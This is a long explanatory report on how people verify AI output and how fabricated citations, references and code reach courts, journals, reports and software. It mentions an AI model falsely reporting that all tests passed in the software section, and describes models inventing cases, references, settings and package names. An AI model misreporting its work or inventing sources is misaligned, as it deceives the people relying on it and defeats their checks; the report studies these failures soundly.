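In the largest survey of workers, researchers at the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Desmarais (2025) reports that most employees admitted using AI results at work without fact-checking them. Many of these employees may resemble the majority in Kelley and colleagues who reported checking at least sometimes, because someone who checks a contract but not an email could truthfully give both answers.

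AI adoption had risen markedly since 2022 while trust had fallen in the 17 countries the Melbourne team had surveyed before, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*. *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, by team members Lockey and Gillespie, reports that workers with AI training engage more critically with AI and make fewer errors. Training may help, but employers who provide it may also supervise work more closely, and a survey can't easily separate the two effects. Fewer than half of employees had received any training or policy guidance.

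Companies with a commercial interest have produced many of the other figures. Resume Now, which offers an AI résumé-writing tool, polled more than 1,000 employed US adults. According to Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026), 35% said they rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it. Four months later, Human Resources Director covered another Resume Now poll in *No AI takeover* (2026), under a far more reassuring headline that nearly all workers rely on human judgment before turning to technology. The results needn't conflict, because a person can consult a colleague first and still paste in a chatbot's answer unread.

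Engineers report much more checking. Omni Calculator, an online calculator company, polled over 400 engineering professionals and students, and nearly nine in ten said they verified AI output before relying on it, according to Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026). By contrast, "barely any workers" verify what AI tells them, according to the headline of Cawley's October article, *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* (2026). Engineers may well be more careful than office workers, but the polls used different questions and samples, so they are weak evidence of how much more careful.

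In a poll for the British AI company UnlikelyAI, respondents estimated that employees in their organisations spent 2 hours 41 minutes a week using AI and 2 hours 30 minutes verifying, checking or redoing its output, according to Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower not faster*. That is 56 minutes for every hour of use. Respondents were estimating other people's time as well as their own, and the figure combines checking with redoing work. UnlikelyAI also has a commercial interest in how much time unreliable AI wastes.

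Checking takes so long partly because checkers don't know whether a document contains an error, where the error might be or what form it might take, according to Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech. Writers usually know when a document is good enough, but "when to stop verification is less obvious", she says in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026). This complicates the earlier calculation of when a check is worth making, which assumed a check of known length. A worker can open one reference in a minute, but can't know in advance how long it will take to establish that a 20-page report is sound.

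### What conversation logs capture

Biswas and Lin studied chats from April 2023 to October 2025 that people had shared publicly or agreed to let researchers collect. They found 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of these, the user visibly scrutinized the claim or recommendation by asking for support or disputing it.

The real rate of checking could be much higher. A user who reads an answer, confirms it in another browser tab and returns with the next question counts as accepting it. If a fifth of the users who seemed to accept an answer did this, people would have scrutinised about 43% of answers in some way. The logs also leave out any answer that received no reply, so they exclude people who left to look for better evidence or because they were satisfied.

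On the other hand, visible scrutiny includes asking the same chatbot "Are you sure?", which may do little to expose an error. An AI model labelled the replies. When a person reviewed samples of its labels, 89% of the replies labelled as requests for support and 92% of those labelled as disputes were correct. Nobody measured how many requests and disputes the model missed.

Scrutiny was much more common in some conversations than in others. Among the 18,847 conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, the tenth with the most visible scrutiny had it in at least 70% of those exchanges. Conversations that opened with a request for technical help were nearly three times as likely to be in this group as those that opened with a writing task (14.0% against 5.2%).

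The logs give little evidence that users become more suspicious after catching a mistake. Users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to scrutinise an answer if they had scrutinised the previous one, but most of that difference arises because some conversations contain a lot of scrutiny throughout. When Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation, the association largely disappeared, although it remained slightly positive in longer conversations.

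The wording of an answer was only weakly related to what users did next. When an answer expressed uncertainty, the ratio of requests for support to acceptances was about 10% higher. The subject, purpose and stage of the conversation predicted users' replies better than the features of the answer did, though neither predicted them well.

Answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority about 24 times as often as they included a written web address. The true ratio is probably closer to 16 to 1, because about a third of the apparent appeals to authority that Biswas and Lin examined were misclassified. Some links may also have been lost when people exported their chats. Only 0.5% of the recorded answers from Perplexity, an AI search service built around showing its sources, included a written web address, so the logs don't reliably show what its users saw on screen.

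Users were more likely to question an answer that contained a web address. Compared with acceptances, requests for support were about 1.7 times as common and disputes about 1.9 times. Links may give people something specific to dispute, or sceptical users may be more likely to ask for links.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looks at whether people are less critical of work that appears finished. Anthropic used AI to classify 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, all with several exchanges. About one in eight produced what the company calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. In these conversations, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely than in the others to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing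 context.

Anthropic offers three possible explanations. A polished result may seem to need no further questions. Accuracy may matter less for some of these tasks, such as designing a screen layout. Or users may be checking elsewhere, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. The last explanation is especially plausible for programs, because running one is often a better test than asking Claude about it. A colleague's review of a document is less reassuring, because the colleague may assume the sender has already checked the facts.

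Anthropic also found that users who refined Claude's work over several exchanges were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as those who didn't. It recommends "staying in the conversation" for this reason. But it recorded only whether each behaviour occurred at least once, and a longer conversation gives a user more chances to question something. Anthropic acknowledges that the people in its sample were probably more experienced with AI than the public.

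### What people do when researchers track their browsing

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tracked checking outside the chat with a browser extension that participants installed and that recorded which pages they opened. The 199 people in the final sample answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the page, which was right for three questions and wrong for three. They could click a button to open a Google search or use any other source, including another chatbot.

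On all six questions, 82 people opened at least one page that wasn't an AI tool, while 63 never did and 54 did so on only some questions. On average, people opened such a page for about 55% of the questions, but that average describes very few of them. If everyone had had the same 55% chance each time, only about six people would have opened such a page for every question and about two for none.

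Participants' own accounts suggest a more selective approach to checking than their browsing does. When Yazan and colleagues asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Only 33 said that they always checked, although 82 had opened an outside page every time. The researchers hadn't asked how often people checked, though, and some of the 115 may have found that their conditions applied to all six questions.

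People were also about as likely to open an outside page when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. They were more likely to open one when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but this belief led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones. People who trusted chatbots less checked more. The researchers measured trust after the task, so it isn't clear how much distrust led people to check and how much finding errors made them distrustful.

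Opening a larger number of ordinary web pages was not associated with higher accuracy, partly because Yazan and colleagues wrote the questions to exploit conflicting sources. One question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. Their answer was 2009, when France did so, but the chatbot's wrong answer was 2000, when Estonia created a legal basis for access. Someone searching could easily find a page about Estonia and take it as confirmation. The experiment shows that a search can fail to expose an error, but it probably understates how well searching works on ordinary questions.

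Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting a second AI as an alternative way to check answers. In their study, people who tended to do this were more accurate overall, but a given person was no more accurate on questions where they used a second AI more than usual. The difference may therefore come from the kind of people who consult several AI tools. The association was also clearest when the first chatbot was right. When it was wrong, the association was small enough to be due to chance, so a second AI may have done more to reassure people about correct answers than to expose wrong ones.

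Half the participants saw a warm version of the chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high as with the neutral version. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was nearly the same size but narrowly missed statistical significance. Yazan and colleagues therefore treat the effect as specific to wrong answers, but warmth may have made people more inclined to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. The warm version had no detectable effect on whether participants opened other sources.

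These participants probably checked more than people do in ordinary life. They knew the extension was recording them, and they had a search button in front of them. Most people who started the survey quit when they learned they had to install the extension. The researchers also removed anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes, which would have excluded some of those least inclined to check.

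### When nobody has to answer for the check

In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz define "AI complacency" as an employee's tendency to deliberately not check AI output, even when it contains errors. Their paper, which the *Journal of Service Management* accepted in March 2026, describes six experiments with 1,370 participants, including one with 160 service employees. They conclude that the main cause is a lack of accountability for monitoring AI output.

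Axios summarises the finding as nobody paying attention to the errors, but Le and Kunz make a slightly different point. A manager might notice every mistake after it reaches a customer and still have given nobody the job of catching it first. An employee who checks is then doing extra work nobody asked for, and one who doesn't can reasonably say it wasn't their responsibility.

Weak accountability had a stronger effect when tasks were complex and workloads were heavy. Complex work gives an AI more opportunities to make mistakes, and busy employees have less time to find them. Complacent employees were less likely to act on wrong output when they were held accountable for the results of their work.

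Complacency in this sense differs from cognitive surrender because a complacent employee knows the answer needs checking but doesn't check it. Telling such an employee that AI makes mistakes won't help much.

The next person may then have to do the checking. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), a study of working habits, 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work to the recipient. When senders skipped their own review, recipients had to verify claims, cut unnecessary text or redo the work. One respondent complained of polished drafts whose "confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics".

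Another respondent hated receiving AI-generated work with a note asking the reader to verify it, and compared this to subcontracting. The irritation is understandable, but without the note the recipient would have no warning that the facts still need checking.

Recipients also have to guess how carefully a colleague has worked. Seventy-six respondents treated stock AI phrasing or formatting as a sign that nobody had reviewed the text. They will sometimes be wrong, since a careful reviewer may verify every figure without removing the clichés, and a less careful one may edit the prose well but leave in an invented reference.

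### Habit or a response to stakes

The browsing data provide the best evidence that checking is a habit. Given the same questions and the same search button, most people either always looked elsewhere or never did. The deference view doesn't easily explain the 82 who always looked elsewhere, and if people checked selectively, we would expect more of them to have done so only some of the time.

But every question in that experiment carried the same 10p reward, so a person who decides whether to check based on the stakes would have had little reason to check some answers and not others. That person might check none of the six answers in the experiment and still check one about a child's medicine. Consistency across similar questions doesn't show that people would be equally consistent when an error could hurt someone.

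It is also unclear from the logs whether people check more when the stakes are higher. Scrutiny varied greatly between conversations, but Biswas and Lin could not follow one person from a casual question to a serious one. The rate was higher in conversations about technical help, which might be because more was at stake. It could equally be because such errors are easy to notice, since a user whose program crashes has an obvious reason to go back and complain.

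Le and Kunz's experiments are better evidence that people respond to consequences, because the researchers compared employees with more and less accountability. Shaw and Nave similarly found that people who received payment and feedback rejected more of a chatbot's wrong answers. In both cases, though, the consequences fell on the person checking, which is different from responding to the harm an error would do to somebody else. The health survey gives little sign that people check chatbots more on serious subjects, although it is too small to rule this out.

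Checking therefore looks like a habit that can change with the stakes, especially when people are held responsible for skipping it. The evidence that checking is a habit is stronger than the evidence that stakes affect it, because none of these studies tracked the same people's browsing on both trivial and serious questions.

If the habit holds in ordinary use, people who rarely look at another source will pass on a disproportionate share of unchecked fabrications. Adding links to answers would do little for someone who never opens them. A nurse who usually copies references straight into her notes may also copy the most important one without checking it, unless someone at the school expects her to have looked it up.

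## How fabrications get into court filings, papers and reports

An invented citation is easier to trace in a court filing or scientific paper than in a school nurse's note to parents, because lawyers and scientists sign their work and cite sources that other people can look up. Usually, an AI model drafts a passage with references that look right, the author signs the document without opening them, and the next reader assumes that the author checked them. Court cases are the easiest to follow because judges sometimes explain publicly what went wrong.

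### Two rulings that did not exist

In June 2025 the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the main public prosecutor in England and Wales, was opposing two people's appeals against extradition on behalf of the Romanian courts. To show that judges still followed a 2008 House of Lords ruling, *Pilecki v Poland*, it cited cases including two that do not exist, *Vlad v Romania*, dated 2017, and *Jeziorski v Poland*, dated 2019. Each had a reference number in the standard form.

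*Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* (Sweeting, 2026), the High Court judgment on the appeals, describes how the two cases went undetected. The CPS document was dated 3 June, and nine days later a junior barrister working for the CPS repeated both cases in a second document. In September another judge read the papers, noticed nothing wrong and allowed the appeals to go ahead.

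Both sides missed the error for about eight months and discovered it only as the hearing approached. The junior barrister couldn't find the cases and told the CPS, and the main written argument, dated 2 February 2026, left them out without saying why. The next day the appellants' lawyers, who had searched the usual legal databases, told the CPS that they couldn't find the cases either. A likely reason for the delay is that a barrister can adapt a colleague's document without reading the cases it cites, but needs to read them before arguing from them in front of a judge.

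The CPS told the court that the citations had probably come from AI, but that the critical failing was human, because the reviewing lawyer hadn't properly checked the document. Senior managers then went through 78 other cases handled by the same lawyer and found no similar problems. That doesn't show that the lawyer had checked those cases, because the lawyer might not have used AI for them, or the AI might have got the citations right.

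The appeals failed, and the invented cases played no part in the argument at the hearing. Sweeting agreed with the CPS that *Pilecki* was still binding, so the invented cases had been cited for a correct statement of the law. That probably made them harder to notice, since a reader who knew the law would have found nothing odd in the conclusion.

Another CPS error came to light in October 2026. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) describes a senior prosecutor's written decision to continue prosecuting a boy over something he allegedly did when he was 11. The decision referred three times to *R v J*, a 2024 ruling that does not exist. A chief prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later, according to *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The boy's lawyers discovered the error after the CPS gave them the document that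 month.

The prosecutor said she had meant a real ruling from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that the principles she had relied on weren't in that ruling either. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference to the outcome, because they had already rejected the criticisms of the principles themselves. If the boy hadn't challenged the decision, probably no one would have looked up *R v J*.

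In June 2025 the English High Court ruled in *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official databases of judgments. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, as it would if they relied on a trainee's work. Penalties range from a public reprimand to contempt proceedings and referral to the police.

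Courts can be more forgiving of people without lawyers. The Law Society of Ireland's *London court absolves mother after AI use* (2025) reports that the Court of Appeal found that a mother who represented herself had not intended to mislead, although some of the authorities she cited did not exist.

### How many cases courts have recorded

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who teaches in Paris, started a database of such cases in April 2025. *AI Hallucination Cases* mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI invented. It held 129 cases around the end of May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and Charlotin listed 1,352 in April 2026. The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Roughly two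 thirds come from the United States, partly because its court records are easier to search.

The running total can only rise, but the quarterly figures for 2026 suggest that the problem is easing. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools.

The latest figures will probably rise, however, because some decisions take time to reach the database. The total was 2,184 on 10 October, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026), so Charlotin added about 150 cases over the next six weeks. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, at most 117 of those could be from the fourth quarter, and at least 33 were older.

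People without lawyers account for most of these cases. Willison (2025) quotes the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, who found that most of the American cases involved people representing themselves. In the United Kingdom, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, which reached 100 cases in October. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of them to people or companies without separate lawyers and 18% to lawyers and their firms. The other 18% are mixed or unclear.

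Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes more errors. They may also depend on who reads the filings. A lawyer facing an unrepresented opponent can use a legal database to look up every case the opponent cites, but the opponent may not know how to check the lawyer's citations. If so, lawyers' fabrications would go unnoticed more often.

Judgments can also be wrong about who caught an error. In the Romanian appeals, the CPS first told the court that its own barristers had not noticed the invented cases until the other side raised them. Sweeting repeated this in a draft judgment, and the CPS corrected the account only in June 2026.

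The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and shared its results with the Guardian in November 2026. It found at least 25 cases that year involving undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two oil companies relied on an invented ruling that the AI had attributed to a senior judge. In another, a junior solicitor quoted a statute that doesn't exist. The count also includes cases with no invented source, such as one in which a police officer asked an AI tool to write a tear-jerking victim statement. Lee's count of 100 covers the whole United Kingdom over a longer period and includes suspected and disputed cases.

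### Why the counts are hard to interpret

Charlotin doesn't think 2,334 is many cases, "all things considered". Whether he is right depends on how many filings involve AI and how many errors nobody records. An invented case reaches a database like his only if someone notices it and a judge then writes about it. In symbols,

recorded cases = *N* × *f* × *c* × *w*,

where *N* is the number of filings written with AI, *f* the share that contain an invention, *c* the share of those that someone catches, and *w* the share of caught inventions that a judge mentions in a decision the database can find. Suppose there are 100,000 such filings and 1% contain an invention. If someone catches half of those, and a judge writes about one in five of the ones caught, the database gains 100 cases while 1,000 faulty filings reach the courts.

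Researchers know little about any of these numbers. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes an attempt to estimate how much AI writing reaches American state courts. The researchers found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. But one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their estimate with filings from Charlotin's database, so its accuracy depends partly on how closely other AI-assisted filings resemble those in which someone caught a fabrication.

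Signs of AI drafting don't mean that a complaint contains anything false, but they make the falling quarterly count more encouraging. If AI-assisted filings doubled while recorded cases fell by a fifth, the share of such filings that ended up in the database would fall by 60%. Better models or more careful lawyers would explain that drop, but so would judges no longer thinking invented citations worth writing about.

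### When nobody knows where the error came from

On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which a lawyer's brief cited two cases that don't exist. The lawyer admitted that she hadn't checked the citations well enough and couldn't explain how they got into the brief, but denied using generative AI to write that part of it. The court struck out the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel. It didn't determine where the citations had come from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that the company Axis Intelligence listed the case among 48 documented AI incidents, although its own rules exclude cases of unknown origin.

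The lawyer could be telling the truth even if the fabrication came from AI. The CPS traced *R v J* to legal research on the internet, and the Guardian understands that the search had produced an AI summary containing the invented case. A lawyer who copies a ruling from such a summary hasn't asked an AI to write anything and may not realise that one was involved. She could also have copied it from a colleague who used a chatbot. It's also possible that AI played no part, since people garbled citations long before chatbots existed.

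Lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI, as the Nebraska court reiterated. An English judge who ordered lawyers to pay costs over fake cases saw no need to decide whether AI had produced them, according to Prospect's *The weekly constitutional*. Whether AI was involved matters more to anyone using the counts to measure how often AI output misleads people, because some recorded cases may have nothing to do with AI, and some lawyers may hide that they used it.

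### Invented references in scientific papers

In scientific papers, researchers can get around the problem of attribution by measuring how many references were untraceable before chatbots existed. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched two large indexes of scholarly work for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. About 95% matched. The researchers used an AI model to remove entries that weren't academic works and to help repair badly extracted titles, then looked up the rest in Google Scholar.

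Some genuine references still fail this test because they are oddly formatted or no major database lists them. But the share that failed was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the rise to AI. For example, if 10 references in 1,000 were untraceable before chatbots and 14 are now, they would estimate that AI invented four of the 14, but they couldn't identify which four.

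By August 2025, invented references made up an estimated 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, which hosts biology preprints (papers posted before peer review), and 0.39% on arXiv, which hosts preprints in physics, mathematics and computing. The estimated share was 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. Zhao and colleagues estimate that these four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

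Most affected papers contain only a few fabricated references, surrounded by real ones. Authors with fewer earlier publications were more likely to cite them. On arXiv, these papers' last-named authors had published 62% less before 2023 than last-named authors on comparable papers. Newcomers may use AI more, and they also know less of the literature, so they have less reason to doubt an unfamiliar title.

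Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University found 4,046 fabricated references spread across 2,810 biomedical papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). In 2023, only one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference. The rate was one in 458 for 2025, and by the opening seven weeks of 2026 it had reached one in 277. The fake references were hard to spot because they had real researchers' names, plausible dates and titles that suited the paper's topic. In one 2025 article on a type of urinary surgery, 60% of the 30 references the team checked were made up.

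The review *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) presents these two audits together as evidence that the problem is widespread. The audits found the same trend but very different rates. Topaz and colleagues found about 51 invented references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. If papers average about 51 references each, Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central works out to nearly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers, about 27 times as many.

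The lower figure is probably much too low. Practical Neurology notes that Topaz and colleagues left out references without a PubMed identifier, the number that marks an article in the main biomedical index. An invented article has no identifier of its own, so the audit could catch it only if the reference included another article's identifier. The team estimated that 91% of the references it flagged were invented, but didn't estimate how many it missed. Zhao and colleagues' figure could be too high if recent papers cite more real work that hasn't been indexed yet, though they consider it a lower bound.

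Smaller audits have confirmed invented references by hand. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) ran software over 17,842 papers from conferences on language processing. The software flagged 2,950 papers, and the researchers looked up the suspicious references and confirmed an invention in 295 of them. The share of papers affected rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. An invention was confirmed in about 5% of the papers with only one flagged reference, compared with 77% of those with four or more.

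Some fabricated references pass a title search. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, describes one with a real title and venue, but the listed authors, all prominent in the field, had not written the paper. Zhao and colleagues' method would count it as genuine. The audit found 30 fabricated references in 14 papers, and the number at one conference rose from 3 to 17 in a year.

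### What conferences, journals and preprint servers now do

Conferences have been the quickest to act. ACL, the main association for language-processing research, rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference because they cited work that doesn't exist. It ran an automated check before publication and had experts confirm the results. An earlier independent analysis found invented references in at least 53 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. ICLR, another AI conference, has hired a company to look for invented references during peer review, the company's head told Fortune (2026).

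arXiv announced a harsher penalty in May 2026. Authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check an AI's output face a one-year ban, and a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their later papers before they can post them, according to FlowingData (2026). Invented references count as such evidence. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that it may be impossible to enforce at scale, as Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports.

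Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties because an author may have copied a false reference from Google Scholar or reference-management software. This is a good argument against accusing the author of using AI, but a weaker one against penalising them for not checking, since they can't have read a paper that doesn't exist. Still, a year's ban seems severe for one bad entry among 50. In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a blog post about the NeurIPS papers, Jessica (2026) asks whether conferences should retract such papers or let authors correct them.

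Journals have done little about papers already in print. Topaz told ThePrint (2026) that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected.

### Consultancies, governments and newspapers

Reports and news articles are rarely covered by anything like a citation index, so the evidence is mostly individual cases. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to the Australian government on a computer system for penalising welfare recipients, under a contract worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of. It also cited academic work that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte published a corrected version, disclosed that it had used an AI model and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

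Zhao and colleagues mention a US government report on children's health, which a commission led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published in May 2025. Reporters at the news site NOTUS found that seven of the sources it cited did not exist. One was a paper on adolescent anxiety, and the epidemiologist named as its author told them she hadn't written it. The White House blamed formatting problems and released a corrected version. The Washington Post found that some of the report's links contained a tag characteristic of OpenAI's products, which is better evidence of AI use than there is in most court cases.

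That same month the Chicago Sun-Times ran a summer reading list of 15 books. Only five of them existed, though all 15 were attributed to real authors, including Isabel Allende. A freelance writer had used AI to compile the list and hadn't checked it. A syndication company supplied it to the newspaper as part of a supplement, and the newspaper's editors didn't review it. Each organisation could assume that the one before it had checked the list, and readers were left to discover the fake books.

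### Whether later readers are a dependable check

Opposing lawyers have the strongest reason to check citations, because a false one embarrasses the other side and their clients pay them to find weaknesses. Legal databases also let them quickly check whether a ruling exists. They found the error in both CPS cases, but those cases are public because someone found it, so we can't tell from them how often opposing lawyers miss one. Many documents also have no opposing lawyer to check them. Nobody outside the CPS saw the prosecutor's written decision for more than five months, and a person who can't afford a lawyer may be unable to check what the other side cites.

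Reviewers have less reason to check references, since they usually work unpaid and their main task is to judge the research. Sakai and colleagues add that conference reviewers often have to assess many papers on unfamiliar topics in a short time. ACL reviewers caught many invented references, but the later automated check still found others in more than 100 papers they had let through.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who aren't asked to audit reference lists. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published versions. The second figure covers only papers that a journal published, so it leaves out any that referees rejected, perhaps partly because of their references. If both rates applied to the same papers and the two checks were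 independent, about two thirds of invented references would get past both the moderators and the journals.

Editors are no more dependable. Zhao and colleagues found markedly fewer invented references in the most influential tenth of biomedical journals, but among the rest, more influential journals did not consistently have fewer. Editors can also introduce bad references themselves. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an editorial that the editors of a higher education journal helped to write. At least nine of its 31 references cited nonexistent articles or gave the wrong journal or authors. ICLR has announced penalties for reviewers whose reviews contain invented references.

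Errors can survive several readers, which strengthens the case for giving someone a clear duty to check, but the Romanian appeals show that a duty isn't always enough. Everyone who handled the CPS documents was a professional with a duty to the court, and the invented cases still went unnoticed until somebody needed to read them. A duty probably works better when someone must look up every source at a fixed point, as in the check ACL introduced before publication.

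Searching for a source is also becoming a less reliable way to check that it exists. Once a published paper cites an invented article, Google Scholar may list that article as a cited work, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries. An author who searches for the title may take the entry as proof that the article exists, though trying to open the article would reveal that it doesn't.

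## How fabrications get into software

Software has a check against fabrications that court filings and papers lack, because a computer has to run the code, and calling an invented function usually makes it fail. Many developers also write automatic tests, which run parts of a program and compare the results with the expected ones. These checks catch some fabrications almost every time but miss others completely.

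### Inventions that crash and inventions that run

In code, a fabrication can be a library (a package of ready-made code), a function, a setting or a test result that doesn't exist. In *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) define hallucinations more broadly, as any plausible code that won't run, gives wrong results or doesn't do what the user asked. They also try to separate hallucinations from ordinary bugs, such as a misplaced minus sign, on the grounds that only a hallucination is confident output with no basis. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, and most studies of AI-written code count faults of every kind.

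Suppose a school wants its health-records website to log staff out after 15 minutes. The site runs on Django, a popular toolkit for building websites in Python, and a chatbot suggests one of these:

```python
# An invented function
from django.contrib.auth import logout_when_idle
logout_when_idle(minutes=15)

# An invented setting
SESSION_TIMEOUT_MINUTES = 15
```

Django has neither. With the invented function, Python stops as soon as it reaches the first line and prints an error naming the function it couldn't find. The developer can't overlook this and will probably fix it within minutes.

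The invented setting causes no error. Django loads it along with the real settings and never uses it. The website starts, the pages look right, and anyone reading the settings file would think the 15-minute limit was in place. But staff stay logged in for up to two weeks, which is Django's default. (The real setting is called `SESSION_COOKIE_AGE` and is in seconds.)

An invented function can go unnoticed for a while. Python looks up many functions only when it reaches the line that uses them, so an invented function in the code for handling a failed payment may not cause an error until a payment fails. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a synthesis of earlier studies, warns that calls to nonexistent functions can cause subtle faults that basic tests may not detect. Gao and colleagues add that fabrications are more likely in a company's private code, which the model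 has seen little of. They are also harder to detect there because there is no public documentation to check them against.

If an AI model falsely reports that all 42 tests passed, the sentence won't cause an error, because the computer doesn't run it. Someone has to run the tests or read the log to find out that it's false.

### Invented package names

Developers install most libraries by name from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model invents a package name, the installation normally fails. But anyone can register an unused name, and if somebody has registered the invented one, the installation succeeds and a stranger's code runs on the developer's computer. Security researchers call it "slopsquatting" when someone registers an invented name to exploit this.

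In the best-known measurement, Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 and found that, on average, 5.2% of the packages commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and found rates of 3.6% to 5.0%. The best of the five did no better than the best 2024 model. The only open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a similar rate to the commercial ones, but smaller open models may still do much worse. Churilov didn't test agents that can search the package registry before they answer, which could prevent most of these errors.

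Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had been registered about six months later. One of those packages had carried malware, two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the other 22. If about 4% of package mentions are inventions and about 1% of invented names are registered within six months, roughly one mention in 2,500 would lead to a newly registered name. The risk to one developer is small, but 104 of the names came from all five models, so a single registration could reach users of several companies' products. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

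Checking that a package exists is a weak defence. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names invented by small models running on a user's own computer already existed on PyPI, as low-quality placeholders or lookalikes. Churilov's rates exclude such names, because a name counted as real if any package already had it when the model suggested it. An invented article can likewise appear in Google Scholar because somebody cited it. A developer also needs to know who published the package and whether it does what the model described.

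### What developers report

Developers have more experience of AI errors than most users, and their trust is mostly conditional. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 14,304 people answered a question about how far they trust AI output at work:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
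| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, combined the favourable answers in its 2026 survey and reported that 87% of respondents have some trust in AI, compared with 31% a year earlier. Most of that jump probably comes from a change in the answer options. The 2025 survey asked whether people trusted or distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, and 46% distrusted it, according to ADTmag (2026), a trade news site. A developer who always checks the output could have chosen "distrust" in 2025 and been counted in the 87% in 2026 without changing their mind.

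In the 2025 survey, 66% of respondents also said they were frustrated by AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", and 45.2% by the extra time it took to debug AI-generated code. As in other surveys, respondents could report only the errors they noticed.

Developers who trust output they can easily verify may verify all of it or very little, and good figures on how often they review the code are scarce. The amount to review is growing. In *The Hype Meets the Data*, the blogger Askayo (2026) reports that in the State of AI survey of 7,258 web developers, the average share of code that respondents said AI had written rose from 28% in 2025 to 56% in 2026. Unless those developers now produce less code overall, reading every AI-written line means reading at least twice as much.

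Both surveys rely on volunteers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that frequent users of Stack Overflow are more likely to see its survey, so the results may not represent developers worldwide.

### Whether developers notice insecure code

The best evidence of how well developers judge AI-written code comes from security experiments. These mostly concern missing protections, which aren't fabrications but are similar to invented settings because with either one, the program still works.

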